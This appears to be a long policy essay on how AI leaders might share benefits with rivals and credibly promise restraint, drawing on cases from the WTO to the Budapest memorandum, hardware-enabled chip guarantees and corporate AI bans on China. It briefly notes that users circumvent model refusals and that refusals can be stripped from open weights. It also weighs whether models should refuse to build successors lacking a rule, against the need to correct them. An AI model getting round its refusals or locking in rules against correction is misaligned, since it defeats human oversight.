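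Defenders of engagement say critics fault it for failing to make China a democracy, which few officials had promised. Alastair Iain Johnston argued in a 2019 article that American governments mainly wanted China to take part in existing institutions, which it largely did, and did not count on it becoming a democracy. China has also not fought a full-scale war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, though a clash with Indian troops in 2020 killed at least 24 people.

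This evidence doesn't show what would have happened if the United States had kept China out of the WTO. China's economy had been growing fast since 1978 and would probably have kept growing, though more slowly. Its military spending rose mostly because its economy did, and stayed at about 2% of output or less. A poorer China would have had a weaker navy, but also less to lose from a war and another grievance. The WTO case is good evidence that sharing economic gains can strengthen a rival without changing its government's aims, but weak evidence about whether sharing makes war more or less likely.

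The case also suggests two problems for an AI deal. China got its main reward at the start, in return for commitments on trade, so its trading partners had little left to offer in exchange for restraint on security. The gains were also spread unevenly within the United States. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues estimated that competition from Chinese imports eliminated 2 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011. The resulting anger helped turn both main parties against trade with China. If sharing AI puts workers in the leading state out of work, a later government may well end the sharing.

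### Countries that cannot build frontier AI

Most states outside the United States and China could not win an AI race or seriously threaten the leader, but excluding them is still dangerous. Dennis and colleagues note that automation could take away the advantage that cheap labour gives many poorer countries. A country that lost its main exports might face mass unemployment, unrest or civil war. Its neighbours might be drawn in, but the country would have no reason to start a preventive war against the United States.

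These countries also need different things. About a third of the world's people have no reliable internet access, and in the poorest countries a $20 monthly AI subscription costs at least a fifth of the average income. Power lines, internet connections and AI tools for farming or health would help them more than frontier models, and would be of little use to anyone planning an attack. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from advanced technology, whether or not they could cause trouble without it.

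Sharing AI benefits with third countries can worsen relations between the main rivals. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect the United States and China to use such sharing to compete for influence, much as they use foreign aid. Countries that accept help may then have to choose a side, as European governments did over the Marshall Plan. Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that large markets such as India could use their bargaining power to demand better terms.

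*Chips for Peace*, a 2024 proposal by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe, would have the United States and its allies regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with countries that joined them, and keep key technology such as advanced chips from countries that might undermine these rules. This could be a generous offer for a country like Kenya or Brazil, but if China stayed outside, it would face larger and better organised chip controls than today's. The programme could therefore make poorer countries more stable while giving Beijing more reason to fear falling behind, unless it also included terms that China could realistically accept.

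## Can a leader convince rivals that it will not abuse its lead?

Sharing the gains from AI reassures a rival only if the rival expects the sharing to continue. In the worked example of preventive war, halving the rival's trust doubled the share the leader had to promise, from 22% to 44%. A leader that could prove its good intentions could therefore keep the peace by promising a smaller share.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States might convince rivals that it will not abuse a lead in AI. They define restraint as a policy of not threatening rivals' survival, even if AI would make that easy. They doubt that any promise would fully reassure a rival that was sure the United States could destroy it and wanted to, but a less certain rival might need much less reassurance.

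This narrow promise would still let the United States outgrow China, keep its best chips for itself and defend its allies, so it would do little to reassure a Chinese government that mainly feared poverty or the loss of Taiwan.

### Why a promise made today may not last

A penalty that would hurt the leader today may mean little once it is far stronger. A trillion dollars is about 3% of what the American economy produces in a year, but it would be only 0.3% if AI raised output tenfold.

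Intentions can also change. In 2015 the United States and five other powers agreed to lift sanctions on Iran in return for limits on its nuclear programme. Three years later a new American president withdrew from the deal, although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. Even if the same leaders stayed in office, their intentions might change once they could dominate everyone else. No government has ever held that much power, so rivals have no precedent for how one would behave.

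Patell and Guest model the problem as a game in which a rival can attack before the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage, or wait and hope the leader will not abuse it. If, to use invented numbers, each side would lose 20 points from war and the rival would lose 80 from domination, the rival will wait only if it thinks the chance of domination is 25% or less. A rival certain that the present American government is peaceful could still attack if it sees a 30% chance that this government or a later one will turn aggressive.

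### Four ways to pay for a promise

An aggressive leader can make the same peaceful speeches as a restrained one, so rivals look for signals that require some sacrifice. Patell and Guest classify these signals using a scheme by the political scientist Kai Quek.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays | Example | What an aggressive leader would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its promise | A public pledge that puts its reputation at stake | Promise, then break its word if the penalty is smaller than the gain |
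| Sunk cost | Now, however it behaves later | Expensive research into making AI obey rules against aggression | Pay, wait and attack |
| Instalment cost | Later, however it behaves | Yearly funding for an inspection agency | Pay, wait and attack |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps its promise | A deposit with a third party | Keep its promise if the deposit is large enough |

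A leader cannot use sunk costs to show that it is restrained, because an aggressive leader has more to gain from being believed. Suppose war would mean a loss of 20 for either type of leader, and domination is worth 100 to an aggressive leader and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained leader would pay up to 20 to avoid war. The aggressive leader would pay up to 120, because avoiding war also gives it the chance to dominate later. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive leader would also deter the restrained one, so the rival learns nothing from seeing a leader pay. Paying in instalments makes no difference, since the leader owes the money whether or not it attacks.

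Tying hands and reducible costs can work because they lower what the leader gains by attacking. Suppose an aggressive leader would gain 100 from an attack. If breaking its promise would lose it more than 100, even an aggressive leader would keep the promise, and the rival wouldn't need to know which kind of leader it faced. If it would lose only 60, an aggressive leader would promise restraint, wait, attack and still come out 40 ahead.

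Reputational damage alone probably would not be that large a penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained by it. Patell and Guest think the penalty would still be more than zero, because a government might prefer leading a prosperous world to ruling a resentful one.

In one case in the appendix to their paper, a costly signal does expose an aggressive leader. If that leader believes that dangerous rivals will catch up unless it uses its advantage, it may prefer an early war to binding itself. With the numbers above, it would refuse any promise that carried a penalty of more than 120, and its refusal would reveal its intentions. RAND's finding that a state might fight to keep a monopoly on AGI suggests that such leaders are possible.

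### What Washington could do now

Patell and Guest recommend combining many weak measures. Regular talks prove little about what a government will want in ten years, but if successive governments keep stating the same aims, a rival has some evidence that those aims are stable. Presidents could also appoint military leaders with a record of caring about other countries' sovereignty.

Congress could make it harder for a president to order a surprise attack. Under American law, a president who uses force without congressional approval must report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. Administrations have found ways to avoid these limits, for example by arguing that the 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as hostilities. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before significant conflicts, which it defined as combat operations by members of the armed forces lasting more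 than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition because it could take only a few hours and involve no soldiers. Any new law would have to cover such attacks, as well as covert ones, to do much to reassure Beijing.

The government could also have rules about sovereignty written into AI systems. Developers already publish specifications of how their models should behave and train the models to follow them. A specification could require a model to refuse to help destroy another state. But no developer can yet guarantee that a model will obey such a rule. Users keep finding ways around refusals, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply remove the refusals altogether. For now, the rule would work mainly as a public pledge, which would be somewhat stronger if the government could change the rule only through an open process.

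Some of these measures could backfire. If Washington suddenly announced limits on AI-designed weapons, rivals might conclude that it would soon have such weapons.

### Making domination impossible

A stronger option is what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, an action that leaves the leader unable to carry out the threat. The leader might build AI that cannot design a weapon capable of disarming its rivals, or AI that could design one but always refuses. A rival that could confirm this would not need to guess anyone's intentions.

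A rival would find it very hard to confirm that the leader will not abuse its lead. The rival would have to inspect every powerful system it knew about, while the leader tried to hide how those systems worked. The rival would also need to be sure that no secret systems existed, which would probably mean tracking most of the computing power in the leading state.

The guarantee would also have to cover technology developed with AI's help. An AI system may help oceanographers build better sensors, which a navy could then use to find submarines without any AI. The leader would lose much of the benefit of AI if it kept AI out of all such research.

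Finally, AI systems help build their successors, so a safe system might help produce an unsafe one. Developers could try to make each system refuse to work on a successor that lacked the same rule. But they also need to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A rule that nobody could remove would stay in place even if it turned out to be a mistake, and someone malicious could use the same method to lock in their own rules.

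Weapons might be easier to restrict than general AI. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields", weapons that fire only after an enemy attacks. The owner might make such a weapon detect an attack that never happened, and the enemy might prevent it from detecting a real one. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory is simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. Either kind would reassure a rival only if it made up most of the leader's arsenal.

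The United States and the Soviet Union once gave each other a limited guarantee of this sort. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 barred both from building a nationwide missile defence, so each remained open to retaliation. Each could check the other's compliance by satellite because the radars such a defence needed were enormous and took years to build. The treaty lasted 30 years, but either side could leave with six months' notice, and the United States did so in 2002.

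### Deposits and tamper-proof chips

With an escrow, the leader would hand something valuable to a third party and lose it if it attacked. An aggressive leader could wait to attack until it got escrowed money back, so Patell and Guest prefer AI chips. The leader could keep a large share of its chips in another country and use them over the internet indefinitely, while the host could seize or destroy them if the leader broke its promise.

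Companies already run data centres abroad, so the technology for a deposit of chips exists. It would be hard to find a deposit large enough to restrain a dominant state but small enough for that state's politicians to accept. The leader might also recapture the chips as it attacked, and Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf show that someone else could destroy them first.

Automatic penalties have a precedent in the 2015 Iran deal. If one of the parties complained that Iran had broken its commitments, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, so no permanent member could protect Iran with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, and the sanctions came back. Such a penalty is far harder to impose on the world's strongest state than on Iran, so Patell and Guest consider building it into the leader's own equipment, such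 as a switch that cuts power to military data centres after a first strike.

AI chips might enforce promises in a similar way. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a case with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. This processor could certify that a model used less than a certain amount of computing power without revealing anything else about it. It could also block a large training run until several governments approved. If anyone opened the case, the device would erase the secret keys it needs to issue certificates, and could also disable the chip.

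A rival would suspect hidden flaws in chips the leader designed. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) suggests that each side supply its own monitoring processor, and that the chip lock itself if the two disagree. Inspectors could also take apart one in a thousand finished devices. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one.

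In 2025, commercial AI chips already had encryption and a limited ability to prove what software they were running, but Petrie and colleagues thought the full design could take several more years. Even then, no improvement in engineering would let a chip detect whether someone using it to find software flaws plans to repair them or exploit them. A country that makes its own chips could also go back to making ordinary ones, though rivals might notice in time to respond.

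Even perfect hardware would not settle what the leader should promise. Aarne and Petrie distinguish a promise not to threaten a rival's survival from a promise to preserve the balance of power, for example by capping computing power or giving each side a veto over the other's largest training runs. The leader would much prefer to make only the first promise, since it could then keep its lead. But if an unforeseen weapon appeared ten years later, the rival might be too weak to demand new terms. The rival therefore has a reason to insist on a balance of power while it still has leverage. China has plenty of leverage now because it is only months behind.

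### Why uncertainty helps

So far we have assumed the rival is certain that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Patell and Guest think that real governments will doubt this, and that this doubt makes restraint much more practical.

In the earlier example, a rival that was sure the leader could dominate it would wait only if it saw a 25% chance or less that the leader would do so. If the rival thinks there is only a 50% chance that the leader will ever have that power, it can tolerate a 50% chance that the leader would use it. If it puts the chance of the leader having that power at 25%, it would wait even if it were certain the leader would use it. Weak signals can then be enough to prevent war. A few public commitments would prove very little, but they would prevent the war in this example if they cut the rival's estimate of the overall danger from 30% to 20%.

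A rival may also expect to catch up eventually. The leader's promise then has to last only until the rival catches up, which might be before the leader's intentions have much time to change.

However, peace can't be relied on if it depends on rivals doubting that the leader could dominate them. A dramatic breakthrough could end that doubt within weeks, and a commitment that had seemed adequate would no longer be enough. Governments would have to prepare the stronger measures years earlier, when most people would see no need for them.

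### Two proposals from RAND

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China each formally commit not to attack the other's AI programme. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate anyone. He accepts that the two governments trust each other too little for pledges to be enough, so he would add good intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, a society that can withstand attacks and accidents.

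Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small, uneven steps, with no single moment when one side could take control. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts also expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. If he is right, rivals will have many chances to see whether the leader keeps its word, and other countries will punish a leader that breaks it early, while they still can. If progress comes in a sudden jump, a rival's pledge not to attack will be least reliable when that rival is most tempted to break it.

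He is more persuasive about the danger of threatening sabotage, which advocates of MAIM recommend. Neither country could destroy hundreds of the other's AI facilities without nuclear weapons, and nobody can say which advance should trigger an attack. Each side would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might easily see one that wasn't there.

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy relies on resilience more than trust. It is inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War, and it aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. But defences can also frighten rivals, because a country that could block their weapons would be safer if it struck first. That fear led the superpowers to limit missile defences in 1972. Rideout would probably be more stable if the leader combined it with some of the restraint measures.

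### Ukraine's Budapest assurances

When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads, then the third-largest such arsenal in the world. Moscow still controlled the launch codes, and Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to maintain the weapons. The United States and Russia pressed it to give them up. In January 1994 it agreed to send the warheads to Russia in return for fuel for its nuclear power stations and American help with dismantling.

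Ukraine also wanted protection. On 5 December 1994, in Budapest, it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum. The three states promised to respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders, and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against it unless it attacked them alongside a nuclear state. They would seek immediate help from the UN Security Council if anyone threatened Ukraine with nuclear aggression, and would consult if questions arose about any of these commitments. None of them promised to defend Ukraine, and American negotiators insisted on the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a military commitment like the one NATO members have.

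The last nuclear warheads left Ukraine in 1996. In early 2014 Russia seized Crimea. Ukraine called for the consultations it had been promised, but Russia's foreign minister did not attend the meeting in Paris, though he was in the city. President Putin suggested that Ukraine's revolution had created a new state, with which Russia had signed no agreements. Britain and the United States imposed sanctions and sent aid but did not fight, and in 2022 Russia invaded the rest of the country.

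Both of Patell and Guest's obstacles appear in this case. Putin's government broke a promise that Boris Yeltsin's had made. By 2014 Russia had also recovered from the collapse of the 1990s, and Ukraine could not get its warheads back. The memorandum set no penalty for breaking it, and the sanctions that followed did not outweigh what Putin hoped to gain.

John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep its nuclear weapons because promises would not protect it from Russia. He was right about the promises, but it is less clear that Ukraine had a better choice. Keeping the weapons would have isolated a nearly bankrupt country and might have provoked Russia much sooner. China would not be in Ukraine's position if it accepted an AI leader's promise, as long as it kept its own deterrent. The main lesson of the case is that a weaker state should not trade something it cannot recover for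 a promise that can be broken without penalty.

### West Germany's limits on itself

West Germany succeeded in reassuring its neighbours before it rearmed. In 1954 the United States wanted it to rearm against the Soviet Union, but France, which Germany had invaded three times since 1870, was reluctant. That October Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised that West Germany would not make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. It also accepted limits on long-range missiles, bombers and large warships. An agency of the new Western European Union could inspect its factories, and its combat forces would serve under NATO command. Britain promised to keep four divisions on the continent. France accepted these terms, and West Germany joined NATO in May 1955.

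Germany's military limits outlasted many changes of government. In 1990, as part of the settlement that allowed it to reunify, Germany renewed its promise not to acquire nuclear, biological or chemical weapons and agreed to keep its armed forces below 370,000. Those forces later shrank to about half that size.

West Germany made aggression difficult for itself instead of just promising to avoid it, and others could check that it was keeping to the terms. In return, it got an army, an alliance and the end of the occupation, all of which it badly wanted. But stronger states were also in a position to respond if it broke its word, because American and British troops were already on its soil. No stronger state could enforce the promises of a country with a decisive lead in AI, so West Germany's case is better evidence for inspections and physical limits than for a dominant state's ability to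 bind itself.

### Do people believe assurances?

Experiments suggest that a good reputation helps. Patell and Guest cite work by Matthew Cebul, Allan Dafoe and Nuno Monteiro, who found in 2021 that a reputation for restraint makes a state's assurances more believable. They also cite a 2025 survey experiment on East Asia by Makito Takei, who concluded that the prospect of losing international reputation can make a state's assurance credible.

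Other research suggests that reassurance works least well on the most suspicious people. In *The Price of Peace* (2020), Joshua Kertzer, Brian Rathbun and Nina Srinivasan Rathbun ran two survey experiments with Americans about the Iran nuclear deal. Costly signals from Iran mainly changed the minds of people who were least suspicious to begin with, so opinion became more divided. American restraint might likewise strengthen those in Beijing who already favour cooperation while leaving hawks unmoved. The effect on policy would then depend on which group was in charge.

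The public's survey answers are weak evidence of how governments decide whether to start a war, and none of these experiments involved a state that might soon dominate all others. Beijing can also find reasons in the American record both to trust and to distrust the United States, which did not attack the Soviet Union during its nuclear monopoly but has since withdrawn from both the missile treaty and the Iran deal.

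### Does restraint concede too much?

Patell and Guest argue that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, although many Americans would object to reassuring an adversary, especially by giving up an advantage their country had worked to gain. They argue that a preventive war with China would be extremely damaging even if the United States won, and that avoiding it would require giving up only the ability to destroy China. They point out that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

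This reply works well for measures that require little sacrifice, such as talks, published rules and more oversight by Congress, but it is weaker for those that require a lot. If RAND is right that preventive war is unlikely, sending a large share of America's AI chips abroad would be a big sacrifice to make it even less likely.

If a leader found a reliable way to bind itself, rivals could press it to make further promises. Patell and Guest would limit commitments to reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty. Even respect for sovereignty could be hard to agree on. One of the American pledges they cite is the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which China also declared that Taiwan was one of its provinces.

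## What changes when the leader is a company?

Companies own the most capable American AI models. Private investors put more than $109 billion into American AI in 2024, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. A rival can therefore lose access to AI because a company changes its terms of service, even if a president has promised restraint.

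### How companies differ from states

| | A state in the lead | A company in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Aims | Security, standing and prosperity | Profit, and sometimes its founders' beliefs about safety or democracy |
| Tools | Laws, licences, sanctions and force | Prices, terms of service and regional blocks |
| Answers to | Voters or a ruling party | Owners, customers and the government at home |
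| Promises to a foreign state | Treaties, which it can leave | Contracts, which its own government can overrule |
| Time horizon | From the next election to decades of alliance | From the next quarter's results to a founder's lifetime |

A company seeking profit has little reason to conquer anyone and good reason to keep selling. In a student thesis on the largest American technology companies, Cui expects them to keep looking for ways to operate in China despite political pressure, because they report to shareholders rather than the government. A rival state that feared conquest would worry mainly about what the US government might do with a company's AI.

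Companies can make more credible promises than governments in one respect, because a foreign court can enforce a contract against a company that has offices and money in the country. The company's property then works like the deposits that Patell and Guest discuss. But the company's own government can forbid it to keep its promise, as Washington did to the American chipmaker that had promised to continue supplying Chinese customers. Xiao, in *Three Papers on the International Political Economy of AI* (2025), uses game theory to argue that governments often impose sanctions when their leverage is about to disappear, rather than when it is strongest. If so, Nvidia's wish to sell will reassure China less as China gets closer to making its own good chips.

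A single company also cannot decide for its whole industry. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, measures concentration with an index that reaches 10,000 when one supplier has the whole market. For the organisations that develop advanced models, the index was only about 490 in 2025. Grouping those organisations by country gives about 5,500 in 2026, slightly above the 5,000 that would result if two countries each had half the market. One company's decision to supply or refuse China therefore matters much less than a rule that binds every American company.

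Companies can change their policies quickly, too. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all opposed military uses of their AI at the start of 2024 but had changed their positions within a year, according to Jacobin's *How Big Tech Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bombs* (2026).

### Companies have treated China differently

In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in China that it would block them from its API, the connection that lets other companies' software use its models. The block would start on 9 July, about two weeks later, according to Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024). GZERO Media reported that no government had forced OpenAI to do this and that the company was probably acting as a precaution. Alibaba and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, invited the affected developers to switch to their models, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Microsoft, OpenAI's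 main partner, continued to offer OpenAI's models to some business customers in China.

Anthropic went further in September 2025, when *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* barred companies from its services if they were more than 50% owned by companies from places such as China, wherever they operated. A majority Chinese-owned company in Singapore lost access, although no American law required this. Anthropic argued that the Chinese government could force such companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that the companies could use Anthropic's models for distillation. Anthropic also called for strong export controls in the same statement.

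OpenAI had limited sales to China a year before Anthropic did, although Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) calls Anthropic's ban the first by an American AI company. Anthropic's ban was new because it depended on who owned the customer. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reports that the ban could affect hundreds of millions in revenue. Anthropic's willingness to lose that much suggests that it takes the security argument seriously. But the ban also makes its models harder for competitors to copy, and chip controls slow those competitors down.

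Chipmakers want the opposite policy. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Lisa Su, chief executive of its competitor AMD, told senators in May 2025 that other countries would adopt someone else's technology if they could not get America's. That August, both companies agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chips sold to China in return for export licences. The oldest theory of trade and peace predicts that companies will lobby to keep trade open. But it offers little guidance on whether the chips they sell will strengthen a rival's army.

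Chinese developers have given away many of their best models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how this practice grew as American controls tightened, and quotes Xi Jinping's 2026 call for "openness, cooperation and sharing". Releasing a model's weights is an unusually complete form of inclusion. It is also a sensible way for a company that is behind to win users. Alibaba has kept some of its strongest models closed, so Chinese companies might share less if they took the lead.

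### Selling the race

Companies also influence how governments treat rivals. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues about how the technology industry has used the idea of a race with China to get the policies it wants. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In its advice to the Trump administration on the 2025 AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules.

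By this account, technology companies are power brokers as well as suppliers, because they help decide what Washington fears. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) likewise says much of the talk of beating China comes from inside the industry. Transformer warns that the race could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. China's AI+ Initiative, its most detailed AI strategy, does not mention AGI. But if Washington withholds chips to win a race to AGI, Beijing may conclude that it is in such a race. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the American plan's opening words about "global dominance" made it harder to argue for safety rules in China.

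This evidence shows that companies used the race to support their requests, but it doesn't show how much they changed American policy. Officials had their own reasons to worry about China. Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies, Nvidia for selling chips to China and Anthropic for withholding them. The Biden administration's policy was closer to Anthropic's position, and the Trump administration moved towards Nvidia's. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes that change partly to technology executives who could make little more money from the controls and wanted to sell abroad. Transformer has an interest here too. It says two research organisations influenced Biden's policy, and discloses that its main funder also funded them.

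### Would Beijing see a difference?

Patell and Guest doubt that a rival would care much that companies, rather than the government, develop America's AI. The government can buy what companies build, it may become more closely involved with them, and a rival may believe the two are close even if they are not.

The Chinese military's reaction to AlphaGo's victories at go is some evidence that it thinks this way. Xiao analysed more than 11,000 Chinese military publications using synthetic control and found that AlphaGo led to a significant increase in publications on military AI. Chinese military researchers also treated DeepMind's abilities as a sign of American state power. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, 2017) describes high-level military seminars about the matches. Some Chinese strategists concluded that AI could help command armies, and that battles might become too fast for people to follow.

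When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory reportedly insisted that nobody use its technology for military purposes. That condition does not seem to have reassured the Chinese military. In February 2025, Google also dropped its own pledge not to build AI weapons. Xiao's findings suggest that a company can alarm a foreign military without doing any military work, although publications measure interest rather than hostile plans, and any army would study a promising technology.

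American companies make similar assumptions about Chinese ones. Anthropic justified its ban by arguing that companies under Chinese control would find it hard to refuse their government. Beijing could make the same argument about American companies with Pentagon contracts.

### How governments draw companies in

The US government has several ways to bring AI companies closer to the state. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Export licences let the government decide which customers Nvidia can supply. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies put government work first. In early 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use that law against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon instead declared Anthropic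 a supply-chain risk, and the company sued.

Governments can also ask for voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, according to the Associated Press. The accord is not legally binding and covers domestic safety, not the treatment of rivals, but Beijing could easily see it as another sign that the companies and the president work together. Chatham House (2026), a British think tank, warns that closer ties between technology companies and armed forces could increase distrust between countries and speed up the countries' economic separation.

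Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that governments often prefer to rely on powerful companies rather than constrain them, because the companies add to national power. This gives companies some room to refuse government work. In 2018, employee protests pushed Google to withdraw from Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, though Reis notes that such resistance has weakened since.

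Elon Musk affected a war more directly when he refused Ukraine's request to extend Starlink coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian ships. Ukraine's army relied on Starlink, a satellite internet service run by his company SpaceX. Musk refused because he feared escalation, and GZERO Media reports that even the Pentagon could not change his mind. His refusal may have made a wider war less likely, but a different owner could have agreed to the request, and neither would have been accountable to voters.

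### American lenders in Germany, 1924–31

After the First World War, American investors brought Germany back into the world economy faster than governments restored its political standing. In October 1924 the bank J. P. Morgan sold Americans $110 million of German government bonds under that year's Dawes Plan on reparations. Investors wanted several times as many bonds as were available. American banks then raised money for German cities, power companies and steelmakers while foreign troops still occupied the Rhineland.

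The lenders could move quickly because they needed no treaty and no vote in Congress. The bonds paid 7% interest, well above the return on safe American bonds, and banks earned fees on each sale. The Dawes Plan also encouraged lending by giving commercial lenders priority over reparations if Germany ran short of foreign currency. The US State Department reviewed the loans but rarely stopped them. In 1927 Parker Gilbert, the American who supervised reparations payments, warned that German authorities were borrowing and spending too much, but the lending continued.

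Foreign lending to Germany slowed sharply from the summer of 1928, as interest rates rose in New York and the booming stock market offered better returns. The economic historian Albrecht Ritschl emphasises another cause, the Young Plan of 1929, which he argues weakened commercial lenders' claim to be repaid first. Foreign lenders withdrew more money after the Nazis' success in the election of September 1930. In June 1931 President Herbert Hoover proposed suspending reparations and war debts for a year, but this did not stop a run on German banks the next month. Many lenders had not withdrawn their money by September, when an agreement froze much of their short-term lending. American bondholders lost heavily after Hitler's government stopped paying in full.

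New lending had fallen just after the Nazis won only 2.6% of the German vote. The lenders were responding to returns in New York rather than punishing Germany, so a moderate German government could have done little to keep them. A rival government has less reason to behave well if doing so does little to secure its access. Relying on these lenders also left Germany most exposed in a slump, when losing foreign money made deep spending cuts harder to avoid. Private lending helped Germany recover, but it gave nobody a reliable way to reward German restraint.

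A country that relied on American AI services could face a similar withdrawal. Chatham House notes that investors increasingly question the industry's spending, and that a fall in the market could shift attention from expensive frontier models to cheaper ones. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) identifies another commercial risk, citing a survey in which American opposition to local data centres rose 12 points in four months. Model weights would be safer than a service, because a country could keep running them even if the developer went bankrupt.

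### Promises to share profits

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. The promise costs a company little when it makes it, because such profits are unlikely, and may win the company goodwill.

In the paper's example, the donation depends on profits as a share of world output. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. If the world produced $100 trillion a year, a company with annual profits of $2 trillion, far more than any company has made, would owe 1% of $900 billion and 20% of $1 trillion, or $209 billion in all.

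Even $209 billion in donations would do little to reassure China. If the company divided the money by population, China would get about $36 billion, roughly 0.2% of its current GDP. In the worked example of preventive war, the leader had to guarantee its rival 22% of all later gains. Washington could also forbid the payments, and donations would not protect China from AI-enabled weapons. The clause is better suited to helping poorer countries that fear losing their exports than to calming a military rival.

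No major AI developer is known to have adopted the clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its early investors' returns at 100 times what they put in and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it dropped the caps, and the non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company's shares. The Foundation can therefore gain even if profits never become extraordinary, but it has no duty to share its gains with any particular country. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated changes before letting the new structure go ahead, while foreign governments had no say. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which is a personal promise rather than a claim on the company's profits.

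### Who would pay if a company provoked a state?

The company may be the first target of retaliation. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, an American drone maker that had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its main battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans do not seem to have provoked comparable retaliation. China had already blocked ChatGPT, and both bans sent customers to Chinese developers.

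Other people could lose much more. China's limits on mineral exports hurt manufacturers that had no part in the dispute over chips, and a war would harm everyone. A company has little financial reason to consider these losses. Suppose that shutting out a rival would earn a company $5 billion but add one chance in 1,000 of a war that would cost its country $10 trillion. The expected cost to the country is $10 billion, twice what the company would earn. But if the company would bear only 1% of the war's cost, its own expected loss is $100 million, so shutting out the rival is still profitable. The same calculation could lead a company to sell a rival something that made war more likely.

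The Rhodium Group, a research firm, expects technology companies to get caught between American controls and China's response, and thinks a cornered China might look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait. Washington could require companies to consult it before cutting off an entire country. That would give the decision to people responsible for avoiding war, but it would also support Beijing's belief that American companies act for their government.
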